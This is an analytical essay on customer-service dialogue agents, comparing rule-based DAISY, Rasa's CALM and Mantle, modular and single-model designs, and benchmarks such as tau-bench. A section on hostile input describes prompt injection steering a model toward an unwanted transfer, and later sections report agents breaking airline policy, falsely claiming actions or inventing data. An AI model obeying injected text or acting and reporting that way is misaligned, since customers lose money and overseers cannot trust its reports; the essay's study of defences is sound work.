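The experiment used two public collections of dialogues. KVR contains requests to an in-car assistant about navigation, weather and appointments, and MWOZ contains requests about hotels, restaurants and tourist attractions. For each collection, Wahde and Virgolin taught one agent a single request per category. They then built a reduced test set from each collection. For each category, it contained the taught wording and two others, each with five sets of details, for a total of 15 items.

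The first system compared with DAISY was DF-Net, a neural network trained on many dialogues from each of the two collections. Libo Qin and colleagues introduced it in *Dynamic Fusion Network for Multi-Domain End-to-end Task-Oriented Dialog* (2020), where it beat earlier systems on both. The second was GPT-3, which had no special training but received two worked examples with every question, one of them from the right category. Its search was also easier, because each prompt contained at most three database entries. The scores count facts in the answers, such as a temperature or a street name, and are given in percent, as Wahde and Virgolin published them.

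| Test set | System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KVR, reduced | DF-Net | 51.6 | 60.7 | 55.8 |
| KVR, reduced | GPT-3 | 85.3 | 73.3 | 78.9 |
| KVR, reduced | DAISY with encoder | 100.0 | 81.5 | 89.8 |
| MWOZ, reduced | DF-Net | 37.3 | 41.7 | 38.6 |
| MWOZ, reduced | GPT-3 | 97.2 | 85.8 | 91.2 |
| MWOZ, reduced | DAISY with encoder | 100.0 | 75.0 | 85.7 |
| KVR, full | DF-Net | 68.3 | 57.6 | 62.5 |
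| KVR, full | DAISY with encoder | 92.3 | 32.1 | 47.7 |
| MWOZ, full | DF-Net | 29.6 | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| MWOZ, full | DAISY with encoder | 86.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 |

Wahde and Virgolin conclude that DAISY has higher precision than neural agents but lower recall. The evidence for higher precision is DAISY's scores of 92.3% and 86.5% on the full collections. These are well above DF-Net's scores, although DAISY answered only the first request of each dialogue while DF-Net handled whole dialogues. The two scores of 100% on the reduced sets don't support the conclusion because, as Wahde and Virgolin acknowledge in a note, DAISY could not produce a wrong fact on those sets.

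Recall is low because the full collections contain many kinds of request that DAISY had not learned to handle, and because DAISY gives only the details its lesson included. For example, one expected answer in KVR includes the date and time of a tennis activity, the 4th at 5 p.m., and the fact that the user's sister will attend. DAISY had learned to give only the time of an event, so the date and the sister count as missing even if it interprets the request correctly. More lessons would help with both problems, but Wahde and Virgolin limited them, partly because they feared giving DAISY an unfair advantage.

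The last row of the table must contain an error. It lists both recall and F1 as 20.5, but a precision of 86.5 and a recall of 20.5 give an F1 of 33.1. The recall figure is more likely to be wrong, because the paper's breakdown by category for KVR has a similar error. The recall figures there are 48.9, 48.4 and 43.5, which are identical to the F1 figures and cannot average to 32.1. Recalls calculated from F1 and precision are 33.6, 32.9 and 27.8, which fit that average. If the MWOZ row has the same error, DAISY's F1 really is 20.5 and its recall is only about 11.6. But the F1 table also has an error. It gives GPT-3 71.1 for tourist attractions, the same as its recall, when the correct value is 83.1. DAISY's F1 on MWOZ may therefore have been 33.1, close to DF-Net's 34.8. In either case, the agent found between about one in nine and one in five of the facts.

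The systems DAISY was compared with are also long out of date. Before the DAISY paper appeared, *Constraint based Knowledge Base Distillation in End-to-End Task Oriented Dialogs* (2021) reported an F1 of 38.7 on the MWOZ data for a new system, against 35.1 for DF-Net. *ESAinsTOD* (2026) improves on still later systems, by other measures, and GPT-3 is several generations old. The scores therefore don't show how readable rules compare with today's language models. DAISY's mistakes are more informative because they come from the agent's design and would occur whichever systems it was compared with.

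### An Indian restaurant in the north

One user in MWOZ wanted to go to an Indian restaurant in the north. The expected answer was that two restaurants matched, but DAISY replied, "It is a moderate price restaurant offering modern European cuisine".

Nobody had taught the agent to search for restaurants by cuisine or area, so the encoder chose the closest request it had learned, "Can you give me information on a restaurant called <name>?" The chain for that request needs a name. The encoder compared the words of the message with the names in the database and chose "restaurant", which resembled the name Restaurant Alimentum. The remaining steps worked as intended. The agent looked up Restaurant Alimentum and put its price range and cuisine into the sentence it had learned.

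DF-Net's published failure is easier to spot than DAISY's. Asked about Friday's weather in downtown Chicago, it answered "It will be DownTown Chicago on Friday in Monday", which no user would believe. DAISY's answer is grammatical and true of a real restaurant, but it uses "it" instead of the restaurant's name, so the user cannot tell which restaurant the agent means. GPT-3 made a mistake more like DAISY's. Asked for the address of Ballare, it gave the address of Broughton House, copied from one of its examples. DAISY's written rules kept it from inventing facts about a restaurant but could not ensure that it described the right one.

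Wahde and Virgolin also ran the request with exact slot matching, where the agent goes ahead only if the message contains a value from the database, letter for letter. The message contained no restaurant name, so the agent replied that it was sorry and didn't understand. That was much better than the European restaurant, but it still didn't answer the user.

One drawback of exact matching is that "inexpensive" no longer counts as "cheap". Exact matching also caught this error only because the misread request happened to require a name. If a user had written "Not the Curry Garden again, what else is there?", the message would have contained a valid name, and the agent could have described the Curry Garden. An exact rule for slots is a useful check on an opaque classifier, but it checks only whether the slot has a permitted value, not whether the user made that request.

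### What a misreading can and cannot cause

The restaurant example follows a general pattern, which a little notation makes precise. Let g be the black-box model that reads a message x and returns an intent, and let π be the written rules, which choose an action from the intent and the current state s of the conversation. The agent's action is then

a = π(g(x), s)

The model affects the action only through the intent it returns. If the agent knows the intents 1 to n, the action must belong to the set

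A(s) = {π(1, s), π(2, s), …, π(n, s)}

This holds for any message and any model, even a bad one. A developer can list the set in advance by reading the rules, but which member the agent carries out depends entirely on g.

Suppose that a bank's agent can recognize three intents and that a customer with one working card has just opened the app. The rules might do the following.

| Intent | Action |
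|---|---|
| freeze card | freeze the card |
| replace card | order a new card and leave the old one working |
| cancel card | freeze the card, then ask whether to cancel it for good |

Now 1,000 customers write that someone has stolen their wallet. The classifier labels 900 of the messages "freeze card", 60 "cancel card" and 40 "replace card". The agent can't make up a transfer of anyone's savings, because no transfer is in the set. It also can't permanently cancel a card yet, because it has to ask first. But the 40 customers whose messages were labelled "replace card" have a new card on its way while a thief keeps using the old one, even though the rules worked correctly.

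If h(a, x) is the harm that action a does to someone who sent message x, the expected harm is

P(g(x) = 1) × h(π(1, s), x) + … + P(g(x) = n) × h(π(n, s), x)

This average can't exceed the harm of the worst action in the set. The written rules determine that maximum, and the classifier determines how close the average comes to it.

So the bank can make misreadings less dangerous without improving the classifier. If the flow for replacing a card began by freezing the old one, all three actions would stop the thief and protect the 40 misread customers. But people who only want to replace a cracked card would then be unable to pay until the new one arrived, so the flow should first ask whether they still have the old card. One way to minimise the risks of misreading is to make every action in the set tolerable for every customer who might receive it, which requires changing only the part of the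 agent that people can read.

The set is larger than it looks, partly because the model usually supplies slot values as well as an intent, and the set has to include every value the model could return. A payment agent with a single intent can still send $200 instead of $20, or pay the wrong contact. The limit also applies to each turn separately, because the state changes between turns. Over a whole conversation, the agent can reach any action that some series of readings leads to, including a permanent cancellation if it misreads both the request and the "no" that follows.

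### Why the agent should state its reading

Wahde and Virgolin write that DAISY will always compensate for a misunderstanding by generating a clear explanation of its decision-making. This is too optimistic, because an explanation of the rules depends only on g(x) and s. Suppose one customer writes "My card is cracked, I'd like a new one" and another writes "Someone has stolen my wallet", and the classifier labels both "replace card". Both customers get an identical explanation saying that the agent looked up the address, ordered a card and calculated the delivery date. The explanation is accurate in both cases, so its accuracy can't reveal which customer the agent misread.

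But the customer knows what she wanted and can compare it with the agent's reading if the agent states it. "You'd like a new card and you still have the old one" would show the victim of the theft that the agent had misunderstood her. DAISY's explanations help somewhat, because they include the details the agent used. An explanation of the answer about the European restaurant would probably mention that the agent had looked up Restaurant Alimentum, and the user could guess the rest. But DAISY explains an answer only after giving it, and only if someone asks, which a user who gets a plausible wrong answer has no particular reason to do. If the agent has already ordered a card, the explanation may also come too late.

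In an imaginary conversation in Wahde's 2024 paper, a developer objects when a simulated self-driving vehicle fails to stop at a stop sign with a sticker on it. The vehicle replies that it did not see a stop sign, which is accurate but not much help. When the developer asks how it interpreted the last sign it passed, it says it took the sign for a speed limit of 50 km/h. This tells the developer that the fault lies in the neural network that reads signs, not in the rules for driving. Wahde presents this as a way to find errors in testing. On a real road, the explanation would come too late to prevent the error, because the vehicle would already have crossed the junction.

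It is therefore safest for the agent to state how it has interpreted the request before it acts, or in the answer itself if it only gives information. "Restaurant Alimentum is moderately priced and serves modern European food" would have been no longer than DAISY's actual reply and would have revealed the mistake. This method relies on the user paying attention, and waiting for the user to reply adds a turn to the conversation.

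### Scheduling a patient's day with a robot

Later versions of DAISY do not use the sentence encoder. *Interactive Problem-Solving with Humanoid Robots and Non-Expert Users* (Erol Barkana, Wahde and Suvanto, 2025) describes a version in which the input must match a written pattern exactly, but a pattern can contain optional words and groups of interchangeable ones. The group for "make" has nine members, including "create", "arrange" and "define". If the groups for "want" and "plan" had three members each and "daily" were optional, a single pattern for "I want to make a daily plan for a patient" would cover 9 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 162 sentences. A hand-written network of related words and phrases supplies further paraphrases.

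In a user study, 25 university students played a doctor drawing up a daily schedule for an elderly patient. Each student worked through one of five prepared dialogues twice, once typing to DAISY and once talking to NAO, a 58 cm tall humanoid robot that passed the words on to DAISY. Half of them began with the robot. The agent repeated nearly every entry back to the user. When a user said that the patient should have breakfast at 7, it answered that it had changed breakfast from 7:30 to 7:00, which showed the user how it had interpreted the request and what it had overwritten. At the end, the user could ask to hear the whole schedule.

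The students took 6.3 minutes on average when typing and 8.8 with the robot, largely because of the robot's gestures. But they rated the robot higher on a standard usability questionnaire, at 73.1 out of 100 compared with 68.8, where about 68 is the usual threshold for an acceptable system. Eighteen of the 25 preferred the robot. Most of the other seven disliked speaking and were annoyed at having to repeat themselves when the robot misheard them. Whisper, a neural network, transcribed their speech, so the spoken version still used a black-box model for its first step.

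These results show that people without training can complete a task with a rule-based agent and find it reasonably usable. The study can't establish whether readable rules made any difference, because DAISY made the decisions in both conditions and there was no neural agent for comparison. The study also didn't measure how often the repeated entries helped someone catch an error.

In a second part of the study, another 24 participants each wrote five variations of the scheduling dialogue, and the researchers went through the sentences by hand to see how much the wording varied. Most people set the wake-up time with some version of "he wakes up at 6". One flexible pattern covers these, a small change to it allows for "at 6 he wakes up", and three more patterns handle forms such as "set wake up at 6". Erol Barkana and colleagues conclude that a few patterns per statement cover most of what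 people say when the task is this narrow.

The researchers give no figure for the share of sentences covered, and they left out corrections and sentences that contained several answers. Some of the remaining sentences were hard for patterns to handle. "He should eat at 12" doesn't mention lunch, and "he needs to start the day quite early, 7:15" could refer to waking up or to whatever comes next. The participants were also rewording a scenario they had been given, whereas a bank's customers describe their own problems, such as "I lost my wallet". Written patterns may well be enough for an agent with a few dozen possible statements, with no need for a black-box model to interpret the input. But they would miss too much for an agent with several hundred intents and customers who describe their problems in their own words.

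## CALM: a language model reads, written procedures decide

Rasa's CALM keeps DAISY's division of labour but uses a large language model to read the messages. Its developers, Bocklisch and colleagues, wanted to use the model's ability to understand customers without relying on it to remember and follow a set of steps.

### From a message to commands

While an intent classifier usually reads a single message, CALM's language model receives the whole conversation, descriptions of the available flows and their slots, and the step the agent has reached. It returns a short sequence of commands, typically one to three. The 2024 version had seven kinds of command. StartFlow and CancelFlow start and stop a flow, SetSlot fills in a detail, and Clarify asks the customer to choose between several flows. HumanHandoff passes the conversation to an employee, KnowledgeAnswer looks something up in the company's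 documents, and ChitChat handles small talk.

| Situation | Message | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the conversation | "I want to transfer $55 to John" | StartFlow(transfer_money), SetSlot(recipient, John), SetSlot(amount, 55) |
| A transfer is under way | "Actually I meant $45. Also what's my balance?" | SetSlot(amount, 45), StartFlow(check_balance) |
| The agent has asked whether the customer is travelling in economy class | "sadly" | SetSlot(economy_class, true) |
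| Start of the conversation | "card" | Clarify(freeze_card, unfreeze_card, cancel_card) |

The dialogue manager validates the commands, updates its record of the conversation and runs the flow until it needs information from the customer. Validation can reject a command that names a nonexistent flow or a slot value of the wrong type, but it can't catch a wrong amount, such as $54 when the customer meant $45. If a customer asks for her balance in the middle of a transfer, the dialogue manager pauses the transfer, runs the balance flow and then resumes the transfer. Rasa supplies procedures for interruptions, corrections and cancellations, so developers write only the expected course of each task.

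The descriptions of several hundred flows may not fit into the model's input, so CALM can first select the flows whose descriptions are most similar to the customer's message, using vectors as DAISY's encoder did. Bocklisch and colleagues report that the right flow was always among the top 20 in their experiments. If they measured this on the agent described in their paper, the result is uninformative, because that agent has only 14 flows and the top 20 would include all of them.

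CALM drops fixed intents partly because a classifier normally assigns a message the same intent whatever came before it. A "yes" becomes the intent "affirm", and the dialogue manager then has to work out what the customer affirmed. "Sadly" has no sensible intent unless the classifier knows the question. CALM also needs no labelled examples, since the language model works from the descriptions of the flows.

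### Sending money to John

The paper's flow for transferring money looks like this in plain words:

```
transfer money
  ask for the recipient
  ask for the amount                                  (A)
  check the balance
     too low: say so, clear the amount, return to (A)
  ask: "Please confirm: you want to transfer {amount} to {recipient}?"
     no:  say that the transfer is cancelled, and stop
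     yes: make the transfer, then report success or failure
```

When a customer writes "I want to transfer $55 to John", the model starts the flow and fills the recipient and amount slots, so the agent skips the first two questions. The bank's software then checks the balance without involving the model. The confirmation is also a slot, with the value true or false. The model could fill it from the customer's first message, as it did with the amount, so the flow marks that slot with a setting that makes the agent ask for confirmation even if the slot already has a value.

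In one test conversation, the agent asks the customer to confirm a $100 transfer, and she says she meant $110. The agent updates the amount and asks her to confirm $110. Developers have to make sure such a correction also sends the flow back through the balance check, because an account that covers $100 may not cover $110.

Another test conversation shows a weakness in the written procedure. The agent asks the customer to confirm a $50 transfer, and she says yes and asks in the same message whether there are any fees. The agent answers that there are none and reports that the transfer is complete. The model read the message correctly, and the agent's response passes the test. But if there had been a $30 fee, the customer would have learned about it just as the money left her account. When a "yes" comes with a question, a better flow would answer the question and ask for confirmation again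 before transferring the money.

### Is the model still only reading?

CALM's commands are explicit statements of what the user wants, as Wahde and Virgolin require of a black-box model's output. Turning "sadly" into "yes, economy class" takes more understanding than matching keywords, but the model is still interpreting the user's words, and anyone can check whether the resulting command is right. The model also chooses which flow starts, as an intent classifier does. In an advice article for developers, Rasa writes that the component containing the model "decides which flow to trigger".

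The larger change is that the language model now decides when to ask the user for clarification. In the older pipeline, readable code made this decision by comparing the classifier's scores with a threshold. CALM's model either issues a Clarify command or starts a flow, but it passes on no scores, so the dialogue manager has no measure of how close the choice was.

Rasa does give the model rules for this decision. *LLM Command Generators*, part of Rasa's current documentation, reproduces the prompts for several models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts contain a small "Decision Rule Table". If one flow matches the message perfectly, the model should start it, and if several match equally well or the message is unclear, it should ask. The prompt for GPT-5.2 also tells the model to start a flow only if the message is clear, and then to prefer starting a flow directly if it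 is a "strong/plausible fit". For "I lost my wallet", those two instructions conflict. People can't tell from reading the table what the network will do with it, so it isn't an interpretable step in Wahde and Virgolin's sense.

A bank can leave less of the decision to the model by writing the question into a flow. A single flow for lost and stolen cards could begin by asking whether the customer still hopes to find the card, so the agent would ask regardless of the model's confidence. Rasa's *Thinking CALMly* gives similar advice. If a procedure differs for minors, the flow should check the customer's age rather than let the model pick the branch. If a customer of an online shop mentions "the leather bag", the model should supply only the order number, and ordinary code should look up the product and date. The model may still pick the wrong order, but it can't combine one order's number with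 another's date.

The limit on harm worked out for DAISY also applies to CALM, but CALM has a larger set of possible actions because the model can issue several commands at once and put free text into slots. According to Rasa's documentation, developers can still run an intent classifier alongside the language model. If the two try to start different flows, the agent follows the classifier's choice. By default, the agent doesn't call the language model at all once the classifier has started a flow.

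### Seventy-one conversations

To test CALM, Bocklisch and colleagues built an agent for a travel rewards bank account twice, once with CALM and GPT-4 and once with Rasa's older intent-based software. The agent could transfer money, manage contacts, order replacement cards and search for hotels, among other tasks. They ran both versions through 71 scripted conversations of 2 to 19 turns. The CALM version passed 68 (95.8%) and the intent-based version passed 34 (47.9%). The CALM version also took fewer lines of code and data, 1,169 compared with 1,713.

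In the largest group of tests, CALM passed all 24 conversations and the older version passed 22. Nearly all of the difference comes from the other 47 conversations, of which CALM passed 44 and the older version 12. In many of these, customers corrected themselves, changed the subject or wrote something ambiguous. CALM comes with procedures for such situations, while developers using the older version had to build their own. The result therefore reflects those procedures as well as the language model's reading, and the tests don't measure the effect of each separately.

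The developers sell the system they tested, and they used the 71 conversations as a guide while building both versions. The scores show how well each approach handled a known set of problems after a similar amount of work. That is a fair comparison for a company choosing software, but it is little guide to how either version would perform with unfamiliar customers. Each conversation also follows a different course, so the test doesn't measure how well either version handles different wordings of the same request. Bocklisch and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against relying much on the figures.

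They also left out the comparison that matters most for Wahde and Virgolin's argument, with a language model that makes the decisions itself. CALM might do much better than an intent classifier and still complete fewer tasks than a language model without flows.

### One model against a pipeline

Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025), at the University of Potsdam, made a comparison of this kind in *clem*. In their test framework, clem:todd, a language model plays a customer who wants to book restaurants, hotels or trains. The 117 tasks come from MWOZ, the collection also used to test DAISY. One of their agents was a single language model that did everything. The other two used separate language-model modules to detect the intent, extract the slots and write the reply. In one of these, a program ran the modules in a fixed order, and in the other, a further language model chose which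 module to run next. The table gives the percentage of tasks that ended in a correct booking.

| Language model | Single model | Modules run by a program | Modules run by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81 | 65 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71 | 41 | 68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69 | 43 | 52 |

The single model beat the program-run modules by 16 to 30 percentage points. It was also faster with GPT-4o, taking 4.1 seconds while the modules took 8.6. Smaller models mostly failed in every design, though Qwen2.5-7B scored 26% with the program and 9% alone. These results support letting a capable model control the conversation, and they come from researchers who weren't testing their own product.

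These results are weaker evidence against CALM than they seem. The separate modules didn't receive the full conversation, whereas CALM's model always does. Chalamalasetti and colleagues also suspect that their fixed pipeline was too simple for complicated dialogues. Many failures were formatting errors. The framework ended a conversation as soon as an agent produced output in the wrong format, and GPT-4o working alone failed mostly on train bookings, where it wrote departure and arrival times incorrectly.

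The scores also depended on the simulated customer. On tasks with a single kind of booking, the program-run agent built on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 58% of the time when the same model played the customer, and 80% of the time when Llama-3.3-70B did. A sensible response could even lower an agent's score. In an extra set of absurd tasks, a customer asked for a table for −2 people. Agents often suggested that this was a typing error, the customer corrected it, and the framework counted the booking as wrong because it no longer matched the original goal.

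Above all, a correct booking doesn't show that the agent followed the right steps. An agent that books the right hotel without asking for confirmation gets the same score as one that asks, and the main purpose of written flows is to guarantee steps like that. The Potsdam results show that a rigid pipeline can complete far fewer tasks, but they don't measure how much a bank benefits from having those steps guaranteed.

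### A model that writes the procedures

Maraev, Berman and Larsson (2025), in *Combining Information State Update, Harel Statecharts and LLMs*, use a language model before anyone talks to the agent. They work at the University of Gothenburg, and two also work for Talkamatic, which sells a related system. Their dialogue manager consists of written rules that apply to any subject. For example, when the agent asks a question, one rule puts it at the top of a list of open questions. Short routines, such as spelling out a name over the phone, are statecharts, which are diagrams of the states a program can be in and the events that move it between them.

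For each new subject, the agent needs only a plan and some data. For example, the plan for finding a lecture's location is to ask for the course, ask for the day and consult the timetable. Maraev and colleagues gave ChatGPT one sample conversation and a description of the required format, and it wrote the plan and a small database. A developer can read and correct such a plan before releasing the agent. Language models can also interpret the users' messages in this design, but the written rules still control the conversation.

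The plan passed an automated test but contained a flaw. ChatGPT had labelled every entry as a course, including the day and the room, so the agent would accept "Thursday" as a relevant answer to "Which course?" The test missed this because it followed the sample conversation, in which the user gives sensible answers. Someone reading the plan carefully could have seen the flaw. Maraev and colleagues call the example a toy and have not yet evaluated the system, so there is no evidence on how many such flaws a larger plan would contain or how many a reviewer would find.

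### Hostile input

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that a language model processes makes it depart from its developer's instructions. The text may come from the user or from someone else, such as the sender of an email that an assistant summarises. Bocklisch and colleagues write that a malicious user can't override CALM's business logic in this way, because the model's commands can start flows and fill slots but can't directly remove or change a running flow.

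That is true of the text of the flows, since no message can delete the balance check from the transfer flow. But an injected instruction can still make the model issue a permitted command that the customer doesn't want, such as starting a transfer with the wrong recipient. The flow would then run exactly as written, leaving the confirmation question and any transfer limits set by the bank to protect the customer. Rasa's marketing paper *Enterprise Grade Security* makes only the more defensible claim that separating interpretation from execution mitigates prompt injection.

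*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model will remain vulnerable. It argues that once the model has read untrusted text, the surrounding system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. In the strictest of the paper's six designs, the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one or more actions from a fixed list and never sees the results, so text hidden in a document or database can't influence it.

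Limiting a model to fixed actions makes an agent less flexible. For a furniture shop's customer-service agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a version that compares each message with a list of approved requests and runs the closest match. It wrongly blocks any reasonable request that the developers didn't think of. In their example of an assistant that finds and sorts files on a computer, the pattern shifts most of the work to the people who write the fixed commands, and the assistant loses most of its ability to search by meaning. A misled model can also choose the wrong item from the list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reason that everything on the furniture shop's list is presumably safe to carry out, but a bank can't assume that about a transfer.

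CALM resembles an action selector but is less strict. Its model rereads the conversation at every turn, including the agent's own replies, which may quote text that somebody else wrote. If such text misleads the model about the customer's request, it is still in the input when the model reads the customer's answer to the confirmation question. Another of the six patterns reduces this problem by removing the user's message from the model's input once the system has turned it into a structured request.

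The confirmation is safest if no model takes part in it. Ordinary code should write the question, using the amount and recipient that the bank will use, and the customer should answer with a button. Code should also enforce permissions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an agent never have more access than the person using it, and that the system block other customers' data for the whole session. Rasa lets developers attach a condition to a flow so that, for example, only premium customers can reach a live employee. For everyone else, the flow doesn't appear in the model's input, so no wording can make the model start it. If the condition were a sentence in the prompt instead, it would work only when the model followed it.

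Confirmation also has limits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that people stop reading questions that annoy them. Customers who are asked to confirm every step learn to press "yes". It makes more sense to ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as transferring money or permanently cancelling a card.

### Rewording the replies

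CALM can also use a language model to reword prepared replies to suit the conversation. In the paper's example, a customer asks to add a partner to a credit card. The prepared reply is "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that." In the reworded version, the agent says it can't add users to the card. This is more helpful, partly because it shows the customer how the agent understood the request. But because it is also more specific, a customer might conclude that the bank doesn't allow additional users, when only the agent is unable to add them.

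Bocklisch and colleagues concede that a reworded reply may not keep its exact meaning and let developers decide whether to accept that. Rasa (2024) calls the risk slight but gives no error rate. Rasa's *Smaller LLMs, Smarter Costs* explains that the company's usual tests of whole conversations aren't enough for this component, because the wording is supposed to vary. It suggests having people check by hand whether the key details survive, or having a second language model judge the result. A second model may help find bad rewordings during testing, but it is also a black box.

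In October 2026 Rasa fixed a fault that could leave an agent silent when the rewording model returned an error. The agent now sends the original reply instead. The fix does not help when the model returns a reply with a changed meaning. A bank can avoid most of that danger by rewording only greetings, small talk and similar messages, and sending confirmations, refusals and anything containing an amount exactly as written.

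### From written flows to written limits

Rasa (2025) has since given language models more to decide by introducing steps in which a separate language-model agent chooses which tools to call and in what order, for instance to research shares for a customer. According to Rasa's *Overview* of these agents, they always run as part of a flow, so written steps can still come before and after them.

Rasa released a newer engine, Mantle, as a beta on 20 October 2026 alongside CALM. Developers describe a task in ordinary prose, and, unlike CALM, Mantle by default lets the model decide everything, including what to say and which tools to use. According to Rasa's *Guarantees & Guardrails*, each restriction that developers add takes one particular decision away from the model.

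Rasa's *Skills* uses replacing a card as its example. The task begins as a paragraph of instructions, and the developer adds conditions to it. The model can't start the task until the customer has logged in, and the tool for locking a card stays hidden until the customer has selected one. Instructions for stolen cards appear only if the recorded reason is theft. A few steps, such as checking whether the customer is eligible, run in a fixed order. Rasa's *Constraint Table* adds that when the software can't evaluate a condition, it keeps the tool or instruction hidden.

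These limits lie outside the model, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend, but some of them depend on what the model has recorded. If it records a stolen card as damaged, the software hides the instructions about theft that the model needs. Developers can also require confirmation before a tool runs, and the software guarantees that the action waits for an answer. However, Rasa's *Tools* explains that the model records the customer's approval or refusal by calling another tool, so the model still determines whether the answer was yes.

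Ordinary code can fail here too. If a phone call drops during a transfer, the bank may have moved the money without Mantle recording it, and the same step can run again on the next turn. Rasa tells developers to check for an interruption immediately before any action they can't safely repeat. A bank would also want its payment system to detect and refuse duplicate transfers.

The two engines differ most when a developer forgets something. If a flow is missing in CALM, the agent cannot do the task, whereas if a restriction is missing in Mantle, the model can do the task in its own way. The customer's safety then depends on how reliably the model follows instructions that exist only as prose.

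## Customer-service agents in which a language model decides

Developers who use Mantle can leave out every restriction. The model then chooses each action itself, with only a set of tools and the company's policy, written in ordinary prose. Wahde and Virgolin's rule excludes this design because a black box makes all the decisions. They worried in 2021 that nobody could predict when such a model would fail. Researchers still can't predict individual failures, but they now measure how often the agents succeed, and some also count the rules the agents break.

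### τ-bench

The best-known tests come from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) set up two imaginary businesses, an online shop and an airline. Each has a database, a written policy and about a dozen tools for looking up or changing records. A second language model plays the customer, following a short script that the agent can't see.

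In one script, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants to do whichever saves more money and to know both amounts. She is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The shop's policy allows one return or exchange per order, so the agent should process the bottle's return for $54.04 and tell her that the exchange would have saved $41.64.

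When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that the right actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for any figures the customer needed. A run passes only if both checks succeed. Every script allows just one correct final database, so nobody has to judge the conversation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it processes a return without asking the customer to confirm.

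GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, completed 61.2% of the shop's tasks and 35.2% of the airline's. Yao and colleagues read 36 of its failures in the shop. In just over half, it entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it chose the wrong action, for example by exchanging one item immediately when the policy required it to collect all the items first. In the rest, it completed only part of the request.

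They also deleted the policy to see how much GPT-4o relied on it. In the shop, its score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. At the airline, where baggage allowances depend on membership level and cabin class, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. GPT-4o had apparently handled the shop's requests mostly by common sense. A bank can't rely on common sense, since many of its rules are specific to banking or to the bank itself.

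*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers must carry out some of the troubleshooting themselves. If mobile data has stopped working, the agent may need to ask the customer to check the status bar, turn off airplane mode and restart the phone. The simulated customer has tools for operating a simulated phone, and the run passes if the phone works at the end. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 34% of runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 49%. When the agent could operate the phone directly, GPT-4.1's success rate rose by 18 percentage points and that of OpenAI's o4-mini rose by 25. Many failures therefore came from difficulty guiding the customer rather than diagnosing the fault.

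### Succeeding every time

An agent that handles a request correctly once may get the same request wrong the next time. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page describes a customer who wants to cancel a basic economy ticket that the airline's policy doesn't allow it to cancel. GPT-4o-mini cited the rule and refused in one run, but in another it cancelled the ticket and promised a refund of $208.

Yao and colleagues measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

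pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes. With three successes in four runs, pass^2 is 3/6 = 50% and pass^4 is 0. The published figure is the average over all tasks.

If an agent succeeds 95% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The result changes if the success rate varies between tasks, even when the average stays at 95%.

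| Success rates with an average of 95% | pass^8 |
|---|---|
| 95% on every task | 66% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 90% on the other half | 72% |
| 100% on 95% of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 95% |

The 66% is the lowest possible value, because the average of the eighth powers can't be smaller than the eighth power of the average. In the shop, GPT-4o's measured pass^8 was just under 25%, well above the 2% it would have had if it had solved every task 61.2% of the time. It must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

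An agent's failures are easier for a company to manage when they are concentrated in particular kinds of request. If the agent always fails at one kind, staff can identify it and handle those requests themselves. They can't do this if the agent fails at random in 5% of all requests, because the kind of request doesn't predict which answers will be wrong.

### Scores in late 2026

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, runs the airline tasks continuously. As of 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 led with 80.0%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 79.2% and Gemini 4 Argon with 78.7%. The fiftieth entry had 73.9%.

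GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, so the top score has hardly changed in a year of progress. The test is probably part of the reason. OpenRouter explains that an agent may need to tell a customer about a saving of $23,553, and it fails if it says "$23,552.50" because the grading program searches for the exact digits. The simulated customer can also end the conversation too early. Other tasks are too easy to pass, because an agent that does nothing gets full marks when the right response is to refuse.

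On the phone company's tasks, models have nearly reached the maximum score. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. Some of the progress since 2024 came from Sierra correcting errors in the older tasks, but a rise from 49% to 99% is too large for that to be the main cause.

Sierra's newer test, τ-Banking, is much harder than τ-bench. The policies of τ-bench fit into the model's instructions, but a τ-Banking agent has to search a knowledge base of 698 documents for the rules that apply. Those documents are more like a real bank's rules than the short airline policy in τ-bench is. In an analysis that included Claude Opus 4.7, Sierra reported about 63 percentage points of room for improvement, which puts the best score near 37%.

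### Right results reached the wrong way

All these scores depend on the result. Cao, Driouich and Thomas work at the travel technology company Amadeus, and in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) they went back over τ-bench conversations to check how the agents had reached it. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. GPT-5 then read every conversation as a judge and looked for six kinds of fault:

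- an action that the policy forbids
- a false statement about the policy
- a claim to have done something the agent had not done
- invented or altered data
- disregard for what the customer wanted
- a question left unanswered

Cao and colleagues call a run a corrupt success if it ends with the right result but contains at least one of these faults. The table gives the percentage of runs with the right result, and the percentage that also had no fault.

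| Model | Shop: right result | Shop: no fault | Airline: right result | Airline: no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61 | 27 | 48 | 30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68 | 16 | 40 | 9 |

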